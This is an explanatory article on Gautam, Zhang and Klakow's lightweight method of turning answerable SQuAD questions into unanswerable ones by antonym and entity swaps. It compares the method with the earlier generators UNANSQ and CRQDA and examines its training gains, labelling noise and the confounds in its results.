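# Generating unanswerable questions with antonym and entity swaps: the method of Gautam, Zhang and Klakow

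## Why models need questions that have no answer

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question by marking a span of text in a given passage, called the context. According to one short context about Bermuda, the island's only indigenous mammals are five species of bats, all of which also live in the eastern United States. A model can answer "What are the only native mammals found in Bermuda?" by marking "five species of bats". Changing "native" to "foreign" makes the question unanswerable. Bermuda surely has foreign mammals, such as pets, but the context does not mention them, and the answer must come from the context. The model should therefore abstain, which means returning no span. Gautam, Zhang and Klakow (2023), of Saarland University in Germany, use these two questions in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* to illustrate a way of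 producing thousands of unanswerable questions with few resources.

Models need questions that have no answer because a model trained only on answerable ones never meets a case where returning nothing is correct. The first version of SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset of 2016, held over 100,000 questions that paid online workers had written about Wikipedia paragraphs, and every question had an answer in its paragraph. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) point out in *Know What You Don't Know* that a model trained on such data can do well enough by picking the span that looks most related to the question, without checking whether the text supports it. Real users also ask questions that the text doesn't answer. Gautam and colleagues cite a count by Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2019), who found that for 37% of fact-seeking questions to Google, the Wikipedia page in the top five results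 did not contain the answer.

Newer models still tend to guess. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, comparing how likely each was to begin its response with the top-ranked word for starting an answer and with the top-ranked word for starting something like "I don't know". Across three benchmarks, the models favoured the answer word on an average of 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst. Larger models may not help much. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that were then at the frontier on a wider range of questions, including some with false premises or outdated information, and found that scale made little difference. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse, by 24% on average.

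*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar et al., 2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, defines two scores for the task. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the system's span is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. If P is the share of predicted words that occur in the reference answer, and R is the share of reference words that occur in the prediction, then F1 = 2PR/(P + R). Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system marks "monsoon trough". Both predicted words occur in the reference, so P is 1. They cover two of its four words, not counting "the", so R is 0.5. F1 is therefore 0.67, while EM is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions.

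Word overlap has no meaning when no correct span exists, so Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang gave systems 1 for abstaining on an unanswerable question and 0 for giving any answer, on both EM and F1. This rule greatly affects scores on the SQuAD 2.0 development set, which researchers keep out of training to measure results, because half of its questions are unanswerable. A system that answered every answerable question perfectly but never abstained would score 49.9 on that set, slightly below the 50.1 for a system that always abstained.

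### How crowdworkers wrote SQuAD 2.0

SQuAD 2.0, which Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2018 to teach and test abstention, combines the answerable questions from the original SQuAD with 53,775 unanswerable ones about the same paragraphs. Pairing a question with an unrelated paragraph is an easy way to make it unanswerable, but such questions are also easy to reject. A model can reject a question about bats paired with a paragraph about Chopin because the two share no words. Rajpurkar and colleagues therefore required each unanswerable question to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph to contain a plausible wrong answer, meaning something of the type that the question asks for. If the question is which company somebody founded in 1992, the paragraph should mention a company, or a model could abstain simply because it finds none. Automatically generated data often failed this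 second condition. Levy and colleagues (2017) found no plausible answer in 65% of the unanswerable examples in their own dataset.

Later work gives some evidence that the related text is useful. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers on the internal states of two language models to predict whether a passage answers a question. In one condition they kept the passages that came with the unanswerable questions, such as a passage on the Eastern Bloc beside a question about the Western Bloc, and in the other they deleted those passages. The classifiers trained with the passages were better at telling new answerable questions from unanswerable ones. However, deleting a passage also shortens the input, so the gain may not come only from the passages being closely related to the questions.

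The researchers hired workers through the crowdsourcing platform Daemo at $10.50 an hour and gave each of them a whole article. For every paragraph, a worker wrote up to five questions that the paragraph could not answer and highlighted a plausible but wrong answer to each. The recommended time was seven minutes per paragraph. Workers also saw the existing answerable questions, which encouraged them to write similar ones. The tutorial demonstrated this by taking the question "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" and replacing the agency with "the local government", a phrase from the same paragraph. This is effectively an entity swap, so the tutorial may help explain why entity swaps turned out to be so common.

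Rajpurkar and colleagues dropped the work of people who had written 25 or fewer questions on an article, which removed much of the confusion. This left a training set of 130,319 questions, of which 43,498, or a third, are unanswerable. In the development set, 5,945 of 11,873 are. The best system they tried reached an F1 of only 66.3 on the test set, where humans scored 89.5. The same architecture had scored 85.8 on the old SQuAD. By June 2021 the top entry on Stanford's leaderboard scored 93.2, so systems built for this benchmark did learn to abstain on it.

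Rajpurkar and colleagues also drew 100 unanswerable questions at random from the development set and sorted them by hand.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 9% | The text is about pharmacies that outsource some work; the question is what they have never outsourced |
| Antonym | 20% | An extinction let rainforests spread; the question is which extinction led to their decline |
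| Entity, number or date swapped | 21% | The text gives a projection from a third report; the question is about the fourth |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | A broadcaster waived a charge for some subscribers; the question is what it gave away unconditionally |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Troops left a city and came back; the question is after which battle they left for good |
| Other cases with no answer in the text | 24% | The text names the bacterium behind the Black Death; the question is who discovered it |
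| In fact answerable | 7% | An error by the worker |

Antonyms and swapped entities make up 41 of the 100 questions, and Gautam and colleagues took their idea from this count. If people write two in five of their unanswerable questions by exchanging a word or a name, a short program can do the same to any answerable question, which is then called the seed question. With a sample of only 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 51%. Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Ask Unanswerable Questions for Machine Reading Comprehension*, sorted human-written questions into the same types and found a similar 20% for entity swaps but only 9% for antonyms, with negation the most common at 32%. By either count, the two swaps cover a good part of what people do, but far from all of it. The last row of the table also shows that some questions have the wrong label even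 in human-written data.

### Three earlier ways to automate the work

Human annotation is slow and costs money, and by 2023 researchers had tried at least three ways around it.

In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) set out to fool models rather than train them. They added a sentence to the end of a paragraph that shared many words with the question but did not affect the answer. To create it, they first altered the question by rule. They replaced nouns and adjectives with antonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English, and replaced names and numbers with the nearest word of the same part of speech in GloVe, a set of word vectors in which words with similar uses lie close together. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" They then made up a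 fake answer (Central Park), combined it with the altered question to form a statement, and had crowdworkers fix the grammar. The added sentences lowered average F1 across sixteen models from 75.4 to 36.4. Rajpurkar and colleagues later used only the word replacements to make unanswerable questions, which were much easier for models than human-written ones. One likely weakness is that the replacement name is chosen from GloVe without regard to the paragraph. "NBC" may not appear anywhere in the text, and its absence is a clue that the question has no answer.

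UNANSQ, the generator of Zhu and colleagues, is a small neural network that learns its edits from examples. SQuAD 2.0 workers had highlighted a plausible wrong answer for each unanswerable question, and the same phrase is often the right answer to another question about the paragraph. In a paragraph on schools in the Australian state of Victoria, "Victoria Department of Education" is the correct answer to "What organization runs the public schools in Victoria?" and the plausible wrong answer to "What organization runs the waste management in Victoria?" Zhu and colleagues matched questions that shared a phrase in this way, and where there were several possible pairs they kept the one with the smallest edit distance. This gave 20,240 pairs, of which 17,475 came from the training set. The network is an encoder-decoder. The encoder turns the paragraph and the answerable question into vectors,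 using an attention mechanism that relates the words of one to the words of the other, and the decoder writes a new question one word at a time. At each word it computes a gate g between 0 and 1. The probability of a candidate word is g times its probability under the general vocabulary, plus (1 − g) times the attention on that word in the inputs, so the network can copy names from the paragraph into the question. Of 100 sampled outputs, 54 used negation ("what organization never runs the public schools in victoria?") and only 5 used an antonym. Gautam and colleagues put the network at about a million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On the Bermuda question it changed "are" to "is", which made the question ungrammatical but still answerable.

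Liu, Gong and colleagues (2020) observed in *Tell Me How to Ask Again* that most question-answering datasets have no highlighted wrong answers, so UNANSQ's recipe for training pairs does not carry over to them. Their generator, CRQDA, does not need that annotation. It represents the seed question as E, the word vectors used by a question-answering model trained on SQuAD 2.0. It then shifts the vectors in the direction that makes the model more likely to label the question unanswerable: E′ = E − η∇L, where L is the model's loss with "unanswerable" as the target label, ∇L is the gradient of that loss with respect to E, and η is the step size. The model's weights stay fixed. An autoencoder trained on Wikipedia and a corpus of books to reproduce a sentence from its vectors turns E′ back into words. CRQDA repeats the step up to five times for each starting step size. It keeps a result if the model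 gives "unanswerable" a probability above 0.5 and the word overlap with the seed question (words in both, divided by words in either) is between 0.5 and 0.99.

The best rewrites are hard to fault. For a passage on the James Bond film *Spectre*, "Which company made Spectre?" became "Which company made Eon Productions?", which names the company that made the film. But only the question-answering model checks whether a question is unanswerable, and it checks the vectors, not the words later generated from them. "Who was the first person in space?" became "Who was the first Russians in space?", and Yuri Gagarin, who is in the passage, still seems a fair answer. A question about Bermuda became "What are the only native mammals are found in?What?"

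Gautam and colleagues estimate that CRQDA's two networks have 593 million parameters in total, and they set out to show that this much complexity was not justified. Their own method requires no training. It swaps in an antonym to turn the same seed question into the one about foreign mammals, or swaps in a name from the same sentence of the context to produce "What are the only native mammals found in United States?"

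## Making the questions and checking them

### Antonym swaps

Gautam and colleagues wrote the whole method in under 150 lines of Python, on top of existing language tools. For an antonym swap, the program first passes the seed question to spaCy, a free language-processing library. spaCy tags each word with its part of speech and works out which words depend on which. The program uses this information to avoid three kinds of swap that would probably leave the question answerable:

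- It skips yes/no questions, such as "Is botany a narrow science?" A passage that settles whether botany is narrow also settles whether it is broad.
- It skips either/or questions, such as "Does communication with peers increase or decrease during adolescence?" Changing one of the verbs does not remove the answer from the passage. Both these kinds of question tend to begin with an auxiliary verb such as "is" or "does", which makes them easy to find.
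- It leaves alone any adjective that depends on a question word, as in "How big are ostrich eggs?" The answer to "How small are ostrich eggs?" would be the same.

The program then looks up the remaining nouns, adjectives and verbs in WordNet and replaces one at a time with its antonym. It only replaces words that are already in their dictionary form, or lemma, because replacing a word like "started" would take another tool to turn "end" into "ended". English words don't change form much, so this restriction had little effect on the number of questions. The program also doesn't work out which sense of a word the question uses, so "light" might become "dark" in a question about weight.

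"When did Beyonce start becoming popular?" contains two words that qualify. ("Becoming" does not match its lemma, "become".) Replacing "start" gives "When did Beyonce end becoming popular?" and replacing "popular" gives "When did Beyonce start becoming unpopular?" To choose between them, the program uses GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, to calculate the perplexity of each candidate. For a question of N tokens (words or pieces of words), this is

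perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that GPT-2 gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. The more predictable the wording, the lower the perplexity. The "unpopular" version has the lower score, so the program keeps it and drops the clumsy one. Perplexity is only a guide to wording, however. It can't show whether the passage answers the question.

### Entity swaps

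For an entity swap, a named-entity recogniser finds the names in the question and the context and gives each a type, such as person or organisation. The program replaces one name in the question with another of the same type that occurs in the context but not in the question. "How old was Beyoncé when she met LaTavia Roberson?" can become "How old was Beyoncé when she met Kelly Rowland?" but not "How old was Beyoncé when she met Beyoncé?" The program picks at random if several names qualify. Gautam and colleagues did not try using perplexity to choose the name because changing a name seemed to affect perplexity in unintuitive ways.

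They chose a name of the same type to keep the question readable, because a question about a marriage, for example, needs a person's name rather than a place's. They took the name from the passage to keep the question relevant. Because every other word stays the same, the question still asks for the same type of answer, so the original answer usually remains in the passage as a plausible wrong one. Rajpurkar and colleagues had asked their crowdworkers for both relevance and a plausible wrong answer.

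The program must also recognise when two names belong to one person. Gautam and colleagues tried tools that identify which expressions refer to the same thing, but found it faster and more accurate to treat two names as the same if one contains the other, as "Beyoncé Giselle Knowles" contains "Beyoncé". Neither approach handles accents. Because the program treats "Beyonce" and "Beyoncé" as two people, it could add an accent to a question and label it unanswerable.

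Gautam and colleagues list both swaps as having "0 parameters", meaning that neither requires training a model. The program still relies on pretrained models: spaCy's tagger and parser, the entity recogniser and GPT-2, whose smallest version has over 100 million parameters. The recogniser comes from AllenNLP, a research library whose developers stopped adding features and promised bug fixes only until 16 December 2022. Running the method on new text may therefore require a different recogniser. Anyone using SQuAD 2.0 can avoid this, because Gautam and colleagues released the finished questions along with their code.

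### Where the new entity comes from

When the new name comes from the context, the context may also answer the new question. In *Autogenerating a Domain-Specific Question-Answering Data Set from a Thermoelectric Materials Database*, Sierepeklis and Cole (2025) instead used replacements from outside the context. They generated 99,757 questions about sentences from papers on thermoelectric materials, which convert heat into electricity. A third of the questions are unanswerable. To make one, their program replaces an item in the question, such as a material or a property, with a random item of the same type from a database of 22,805 measurements. The new item must not appear in the sentence or be another name for the old one ("figure of merit" can't replace "ZT"). For example, if a sentence gives a compound's power factor at 290 K, the new question might be about a Seebeck coefficient, another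 thermoelectric property, which the sentence doesn't mention.

This makes it much safer to label the question unanswerable, but a model can reject the question merely by detecting that a term is missing. Sierepeklis and Cole trained three models, and all of them scored above 90% on the unanswerable questions in a test set built from hand-labelled paragraphs, including one trained only on SQuAD 2.0 whose exact match on the whole test set was just 57.6%. They concluded that their unanswerable questions were probably too easy, and suggested instead using a phrase from the context that a tool might wrongly extract as an answer. This is close to what Gautam and colleagues had done.

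Another option is to edit the passage instead of the question. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a program that finds the correct answer in a passage, replaces it with something of the same type, and then searches the text to confirm that the correct answer no longer appears. Swaps in the question can't be checked this simply, because the answer to the new question could be any phrase in the passage. But an edited passage still supports an answer, even if that answer is false in the real world. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026), which draws replacements from a bank of 76,953 entities found in SQuAD's contexts, treats the new entity as the correct answer, so its examples train models to follow the passage rather than abstain.

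### Filtering and yield

One seed question can produce several candidates, and Gautam and colleagues tested whether keeping them all worked better than keeping only one. They trained BERT-large, a language model that Google released in 2018, on SQuAD 2.0 plus each version of the new questions. They repeated the training three times for each version and averaged the scores on the SQuAD 2.0 development set.

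| Added questions | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym, all candidates | 79.1 | 82.1 |
| Antonym, one at random | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Antonym, lowest perplexity | 79.3 | 82.4 |
| Entity, all candidates | 80.1 | 83.1 |
| Entity, one at random | 80.7 | 83.6 |

Keeping one entity swap per seed question raised F1 by half a point compared with keeping them all. The reason is unclear, though near-copies of a question may do little except make the model abstain more often. The evidence for choosing antonym swaps by perplexity is weaker, because it gained only 0.3 points of F1 over choosing at random, and repeated runs with the same data varied by about as much. Choosing at random would avoid running GPT-2 and probably lower F1 very little.

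The 86,821 answerable questions in the SQuAD 2.0 training set yielded 34,180 antonym swaps and 47,624 entity swaps, with one question kept per seed. So about 39% of the seeds had a usable antonym and 55% had a usable entity. The total of 81,804 is nearly twice the number of unanswerable questions that crowdworkers wrote for the same training set.

The share of seeds that yield a swap depends on the dataset. Gautam and colleagues also used the English part of TyDiQA, a multilingual dataset in which the context is a whole Wikipedia article instead of a paragraph. There, 76% of the 3,696 seeds yielded an entity swap, perhaps because a longer text has more names to choose from, but only 24% yielded an antonym swap.

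### What the annotators found

To check the quality of the questions, Gautam and colleagues sampled 100 paragraphs from SQuAD 2.0 and took four questions about each: one by a crowdworker, one from UNANSQ, one from CRQDA and one from their own mix of antonym and entity swaps. Three annotators marked each of the 400 questions as answerable (0) or unanswerable (1) from the paragraph, and as unrelated (0) or related (1) to it. They also rated readability from 1 (incomprehensible) to 3 (fluent).

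| Source of questions | Unanswerability (0–1) | Relatedness (0–1) | Readability (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNANSQ | 0.56 | 0.98 | 2.46 |
| CRQDA | 0.91 | 0.61 | 1.40 |
| Antonym and entity swaps | 0.78 | 0.97 | 2.69 |
| Crowdworkers | 0.83 | 0.95 | 2.91 |

In the results table reported by Gautam and colleagues, CRQDA scored 0.91 for unanswerability against 0.78 for the swaps, a gap unlikely to arise by chance with 100 questions each. UNANSQ was also ahead of the swaps on relatedness, though only by 0.01. These results contradict their claim in the introduction that swapping significantly outperforms the larger generators "on all metrics", and their claim in the conclusion that it beats the previous best method on four metrics, including unanswerability. They are more accurate when they discuss the table and call the method an "all-rounder". The swaps were the only automatic method to do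 fairly well on all three measures, and they produced the most readable questions of any automatic method.

The scoring rules also partly explain CRQDA's lead. Under the annotators' instructions, incomprehensible questions such as "lunch drive what?" count as unanswerable, and many of CRQDA's questions are barely readable. The rules probably lowered UNANSQ's score. If a paragraph mentions two people, Cinnamon and Cumin, the question "Who isn't Cinnamon?" counts as answerable, because Cumin is a correct answer. More than half of UNANSQ's sampled questions use negation, so many of them could be marked answerable for this reason. In the earlier evaluation by Zhu and colleagues, who also used three raters, UNANSQ scored 0.65.

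Judgements of the human-written questions varied even more. Zhu and colleagues' raters scored them 0.95, and Rajpurkar and colleagues judged 93 of the 100 in their own sample to be unanswerable, compared with 0.83 here. The three groups looked at different samples, but the 2023 annotators may also have been stricter. They agreed with each other only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.67 for unanswerability, 0.60 for relatedness and 0.74 for readability. The comparison between methods is therefore more reliable than any single score, though the swaps scored only five points below the crowdworkers, a gap too small to mean much in a sample of this size.

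### Swaps that leave a question answerable

Gautam and colleagues estimate from the score of 0.78 that around 20% of their questions are noise, meaning that the passage does answer them. If that rate holds throughout, about 16,000 of the 81,804 questions are wrongly labelled unanswerable and train a model to abstain when it should answer. Gautam and colleagues give four real examples.

In the first case, a passage lists Edvard Grieg, Nikolai Rimsky-Korsakov and Antonín Dvořák as composers who echoed the traditional music of their homelands. The seed question asks what kind of music Grieg and Dvořák used. An entity swap replaces Dvořák with "Nikolai Rimsky", but the answer stays the same because the sentence applies to all three composers.

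A question about marriage can remain answerable after a swap because the relation is symmetric. The seed question "Chopin's father married who?" is paired with a passage stating that Nicolas Chopin married Justyna Krzyżanowska in 1806. Swapping "father" for "mother" produces "Chopin's mother married who?", and the same sentence gives the answer, Nicolas.

In another case, the answer is elsewhere in the passage. The passage gives the launch date of the video game *Twilight Princess* as November 2006 in North America and "the following month" in Japan, Europe and Australia. An entity swap turns a question about the North American launch into "When was Twilight Princess launched in Japan?" A reader can work out that the answer is December 2006. Gautam and colleagues call the question technically answerable but beyond an extractive system, since that date doesn't appear in the passage. This is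 debatable, because a system could select "the following month" as its answer.

The program failed to exclude the last example, an either/or question that begins with "What" instead of an auxiliary verb: "What beverage is consumed by more people in Kathmandu, coffee or tea?" Changing "more" to "less" makes the other drink the answer.

The method has no step that compares the new question with the passage, so it can't catch any of these. One remedy is to filter the questions with trained question-answering models, as Putri and Oh (2022) did in *IDK-MRC*, a dataset that includes unanswerable questions in Indonesian. They ran each output of a neural generator past six models and kept the question if at least four abstained, or if at least four answered and all their answers differed. In samples of 100 questions, the filter raised human-judged unanswerability from 0.79 to 0.89. The second condition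 keeps some questions that models wrongly try to answer, but the filter still drops a question if the models agree on the same wrong answer, and such a question could be especially useful for training. Adding the filter would also lose much of the simplicity that Gautam and colleagues were aiming for.

### Limits of the tools and of English

Some errors come from the language tools. Gautam and colleagues found that tagging and parsing were notably worse on questions than on statements, because the annotated text used to train such tools contains few questions. This matters for antonym swaps, since the rules for excluding questions depend on the tags. The entity recogniser also seems to handle hyphens poorly. "Nikolai Rimsky" is a fragment of a longer name. Another published example asks why a referendum to merge Berlin with "surrounding West Pomerania" failed, and the new place is a fragment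 of "Mecklenburg-West Pomerania" in the passage.

The questions are also less varied than human ones. Every swap keeps the sentence structure of its seed question, so the method can't produce the impossible conditions or unrelated new questions that crowdworkers wrote. Gautam and colleagues noticed this gap but did not measure it or test its effect on training. They also warn that entity swaps suit Wikipedia, which mentions many people, places and organisations, but may work less well on other kinds of text.

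Other languages would need more work. A German adjective changes its ending with case, number and gender, so an antonym from a dictionary often wouldn't fit the sentence. Swapping place names can also require a different preposition. In English, someone drives "to" Singapore, Switzerland or Central Park, but German needs "nach Singapur", "in die Schweiz" and "zum Central Park". In Hindi, the particle *kya:* marks a yes/no question and can stand almost anywhere in the sentence, so the rules for finding such questions in English wouldn't work.

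Putri and Oh tested something close to the entity swap in Indonesian. As a baseline for their generator, they replaced an entity in the question with another of the same type from the context. If the question had no suitable entity, they changed the question word instead, for example from "where" to "when". In a sample of 100, the resulting questions scored 2.95 out of 3 for relevance and 2.48 for fluency, but only 67% were unanswerable.

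## Training a model on the questions, and how the gains compare with earlier generators

Gautam and colleagues judged each set of generated questions by how much it improved a question-answering model. They added the questions to the full SQuAD 2.0 training set and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the mixture for two passes through the data. As in their filtering experiment, each score is the average development-set result from three runs. For UNANSQ and CRQDA, they used the questions that the makers of those generators had released.

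The main comparison uses BERT-large, which can score "no answer" alongside the possible answers. *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, describes the rule. Each candidate span gets a score for where it starts plus a score for where it ends. A special marker at the front of the input gets the same two scores, and their sum, s₀, is the score for no answer. The model returns the best span, with score ŝ, only if

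ŝ > s₀ + τ,

where τ is a threshold. A higher τ makes the model abstain more often.

| Questions added | Number | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 78.0 | 81.2 ± 0.4 |
| UNANSQ | 69,090 | 77.8 | 81.0 ± 0.5 |
| CRQDA | 124,085 | 79.1 | 82.0 ± 0.4 |
| Antonym swaps | 34,180 | 79.3 | 82.4 ± 0.3 |
| Entity swaps | 47,624 | 80.7 | 83.6 ± 0.0 |

Training with entity swaps gives an F1 score 1.6 points higher than training with CRQDA, the figure in the paper's abstract, and 2.4 points higher than training on the original data. The 2.4-point gain is the relevant one for deciding whether to use entity swaps at all. The lead over CRQDA is large compared with the spread between runs (the figures after ±). Antonym swaps lead CRQDA by 0.4 points, too small a difference to distinguish from chance with three runs each.

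Gautam and colleagues also ran the comparison in CRQDA's own code, in case their settings had put CRQDA at a disadvantage. F1 was 81.4 with no added questions, 81.5 with CRQDA's questions and 82.9 with entity swaps. Entity swaps still led CRQDA by 1.4 points, but their gain over adding no questions fell from 2.4 points to 1.5. The paper gives no spread for these runs.

CRQDA did much better in its original paper, where Liu and colleagues reported that it raised BERT-large from 81.9 to 83.3, only 0.3 below the score for entity swaps. The two papers may have used different data. Liu and colleagues describe a training set of about 220,000 examples including the originals, which implies roughly 90,000 new questions, whereas the released set that Gautam and colleagues used has 124,085. There is therefore stronger evidence that entity swaps are about as good as CRQDA than that they are clearly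 better. Matching CRQDA would still be a strong result for a method that needs no training.

It is less clear why the swaps work. Annotators judged CRQDA's questions unanswerable more often than the swapped questions, but also much less readable and less related to the passage. Gautam and colleagues suggest that a useful question needs all three qualities to some degree. This fits an earlier result from Zhu and colleagues, who took similar questions from other articles. Raters judged 96% of these unanswerable, yet adding them to the training data raised the score of BERT-base, the smaller version of the model, by only 0.4 points. Gautam and colleagues also noticed that some antonym swaps make little sense, which might make them easy to reject and so explain why entity swaps work better. But some entity swaps are just as odd, such as "When did Christopher Columbus begin splitting up the large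 Bronx high schools?"

### Stronger models and a smaller dataset

Gautam and colleagues repeated the experiment with two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT trained for longer on more text) and ALBERT (a version with far fewer parameters). The table gives F1 on SQuAD 2.0.

| Model | No addition | Antonym | Entity | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 76.0 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 78.9 |
| BERT-large | 81.2 | 82.4 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
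| RoBERTa-base | 81.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| ALBERT-base | 82.4 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 82.6 |
| ALBERT-large | 85.2 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.8 | 88.9 | 88.6 | 88.5 |

The gain from entity swaps falls from 3.0 points for the weakest model to zero for the two strongest. Gautam and colleagues attribute this to the larger models already scoring well. That can't be the whole reason, because BERT-large and RoBERTa-base start only 0.6 points apart but gain 2.4 and 0.8 points respectively. BERT itself seems to have more weaknesses that the swaps can fix. The paper's statement that the method "vastly improves performance" across models is true only of BERT.

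CRQDA may have an advantage with the strongest model, RoBERTa-large. Liu and colleagues reported that it raised the model's score slightly, from 88.9 to 89.5. The swaps did not improve that model. Gautam and colleagues did not train RoBERTa on CRQDA's questions, so nobody has compared the two methods on it under the same conditions.

Using both kinds of swap together was no better than using entity swaps alone, and the scores differed by at most 0.3 points in either direction. So a user who wants a simpler method can skip the antonyms, at least for text like SQuAD's.

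The largest gains came from the English part of TyDiQA. Gautam and colleagues removed yes/no questions and questions whose only marked answer was a whole paragraph, which left 8,649 training questions. They tested only the two BERT models. BERT-large rose from 54.4 to 63.7 with antonym swaps and to 62.6 with entity swaps. BERT-base rose from 51.6 to 61.4 with antonym swaps and to 61.2 with entity swaps.

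BERT-large gained a surprising 9.3 points from adding 880 antonym swaps, about a tenth the size of the original training set, but it started from a very low score. A system that always abstained would score 49.1, because 477 of the 972 development questions are unanswerable, and BERT-large without the swaps scored only 5.3 points higher. The result suggests that swaps can help a lot when training data is scarce and the model has learned little, but it doesn't show how much they would help a model that already works well.

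### The cost to answerable questions

The generators produced very different numbers of questions, so Gautam and colleagues also compared them using equal numbers. They drew random samples of 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 questions from each method, added each sample to the SQuAD 2.0 training set, and trained BERT-large again. The swaps did as well as or better than the more complex generators.

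This experiment also scored answerable and unanswerable questions separately. With every method, the model got worse on the answerable ones, a drop that can't be seen in the overall F1. Gautam and colleagues suggest two causes. The model may overfit to unanswerable questions, since every added question is labelled unanswerable, and the wrongly labelled ones may teach it to abstain when the answer is there.

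Because the development set is almost evenly split, the overall score is close to a plain average:

F1 = 0.499A + 0.501U,

where A is the F1 on answerable questions and U the F1 on unanswerable ones. A method can therefore lower A and still raise the total, provided that U rises by more. Gautam and colleagues plotted the changes in a chart without listing the values, so take an invented example. If entity swaps lowered A by 2 points, U would have to rise by about 6.8 to give the overall gain of 2.4.

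Whether that trade-off improves a system overall depends on how many of its users' questions are unanswerable. With those invented numbers, the overall score would stay the same if 23% were unanswerable. It would rise by about 1.3 points at 37%, the share that Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted for Google searches, and fall by about 1.1 points at 10%. If a company's users nearly always ask about things that its documents cover, its system could get worse for them while its benchmark score improves.

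Training on fewer questions may avoid much of the problem. Gautam and colleagues found that 5,000 entity swaps, about a tenth of the full set, greatly improved performance on unanswerable questions and reduced it only slightly on answerable ones. The smaller set is probably the better choice for anyone who needs to avoid losing correct answers.

### Why Zhu and colleagues found the opposite

In the 2023 experiment, UNANSQ's questions did not improve F1, which was 81.0 with them and 81.2 without. Zhu and colleagues had reported in 2019 that the questions raised BERT-large from 81.3 to 83.0. The starting scores are almost the same, and both papers give the size of the set as 69,090 questions, so the difference in results probably comes from the training.

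The two papers also reach different conclusions about swaps. Zhu and colleagues compared their neural network with a simpler method, Jia and Liang's word-replacement rules. With BERT-base, the rules raised F1 by 1.1 points and UNANSQ raised it by 1.9, which suggests that the network's extra complexity was worthwhile.

Gautam and colleagues mixed all the questions together, while Zhu and colleagues trained in two phases, first on UNANSQ's questions with the answerable ones from SQuAD 2.0, and then on the original SQuAD 2.0 data alone. The second phase could undo some of the harm from UNANSQ's many bad labels (the 2023 annotators judged 44% of its questions answerable). The model also saw the answerable questions in both phases, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

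Jia and Liang's rules also differed from those of Gautam and colleagues. They could change several words at once, and they took names from GloVe rather than from the paragraph, which can make a question easy to reject. The 1.1-point gain is therefore weak evidence of how well Gautam and colleagues' entity swaps work. Those swaps gave BERT-base 3.0 points, although from a lower starting score (76.0 against 77.4).

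Capital letters may also matter, though neither paper mentions this. Zhu and colleagues converted text to lower case when they built UNANSQ, so its published questions have no capitals, and they trained a version of BERT that ignores capitals. Gautam and colleagues used a version of BERT-large that keeps them. If they left UNANSQ's questions in lower case, the model could have learned that a question without capitals has no answer. That shortcut would work on the added questions but not on the human-written ones in the development set. Restoring the capitals, or using the version of BERT-large that ignores them, would be an easy way to test this.

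Liu and colleagues' comparison table also lists an F1 of 83.0 for UNANSQ, but this may not be independent support for the 2019 result. The EM and F1 both match those Zhu and colleagues published, so Liu and colleagues may have taken them from the earlier paper.

Gautam and colleagues did not try the two-phase schedule with any generator. They show that UNANSQ's questions are not useful in ordinary training, which is how most people would use them. A more careful schedule might still make them useful, and swaps might not perform best if every method used one.

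### How much of the gain comes from the balance of the data

Adding only unanswerable questions also raises their share of the training data. The shares below are calculated from the published question counts, as Gautam and colleagues did not report them. The row for both swaps assumes that they used all 81,804 questions.

| Training data | Unanswerable share | BERT-large F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 81.2 |
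| With antonym swaps | 47% | 82.4 |
| With entity swaps | 51% | 83.6 |
| With UNANSQ | 56% | 81.0 |
| With both swaps | 59% | 83.5 |
| With CRQDA | 66% | 82.0 |

Half of the questions in the development set are unanswerable. Entity swaps bring the training data closest to that share and also give the best score. This could be a coincidence, but a model trained on data in which a third of the questions are unanswerable may abstain too rarely on a test in which half of them are. Some of the 2.4-point gain could therefore come from correcting the balance rather than from the content of the added questions.

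The original training data has 0.50 unanswerable questions for each answerable one, and the development set has 1.00. A model whose probabilities suit the training data should therefore double the odds that a question is unanswerable on the development set. BERT's scores behave roughly like logarithms of probabilities, so this correction means raising τ from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69. Adding all the entity swaps changes the odds by about as much as raising τ to 0.74. The swaps would thus supply almost exactly the right correction, which a user could also make just by changing τ.

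It therefore matters whether the model trained without swaps had a tuned threshold. *BERT* chose its threshold, τ, to maximise F1 on the development set. Gautam and colleagues mention no such step. They trained their models with software from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Hugging Face's standard script for this task, *run qa*, sets the threshold to 0 by default. If they kept that default, the model trained on the original data was at a disadvantage. Gautam and colleagues released their training code, so anyone repeating the comparison should check this setting first.

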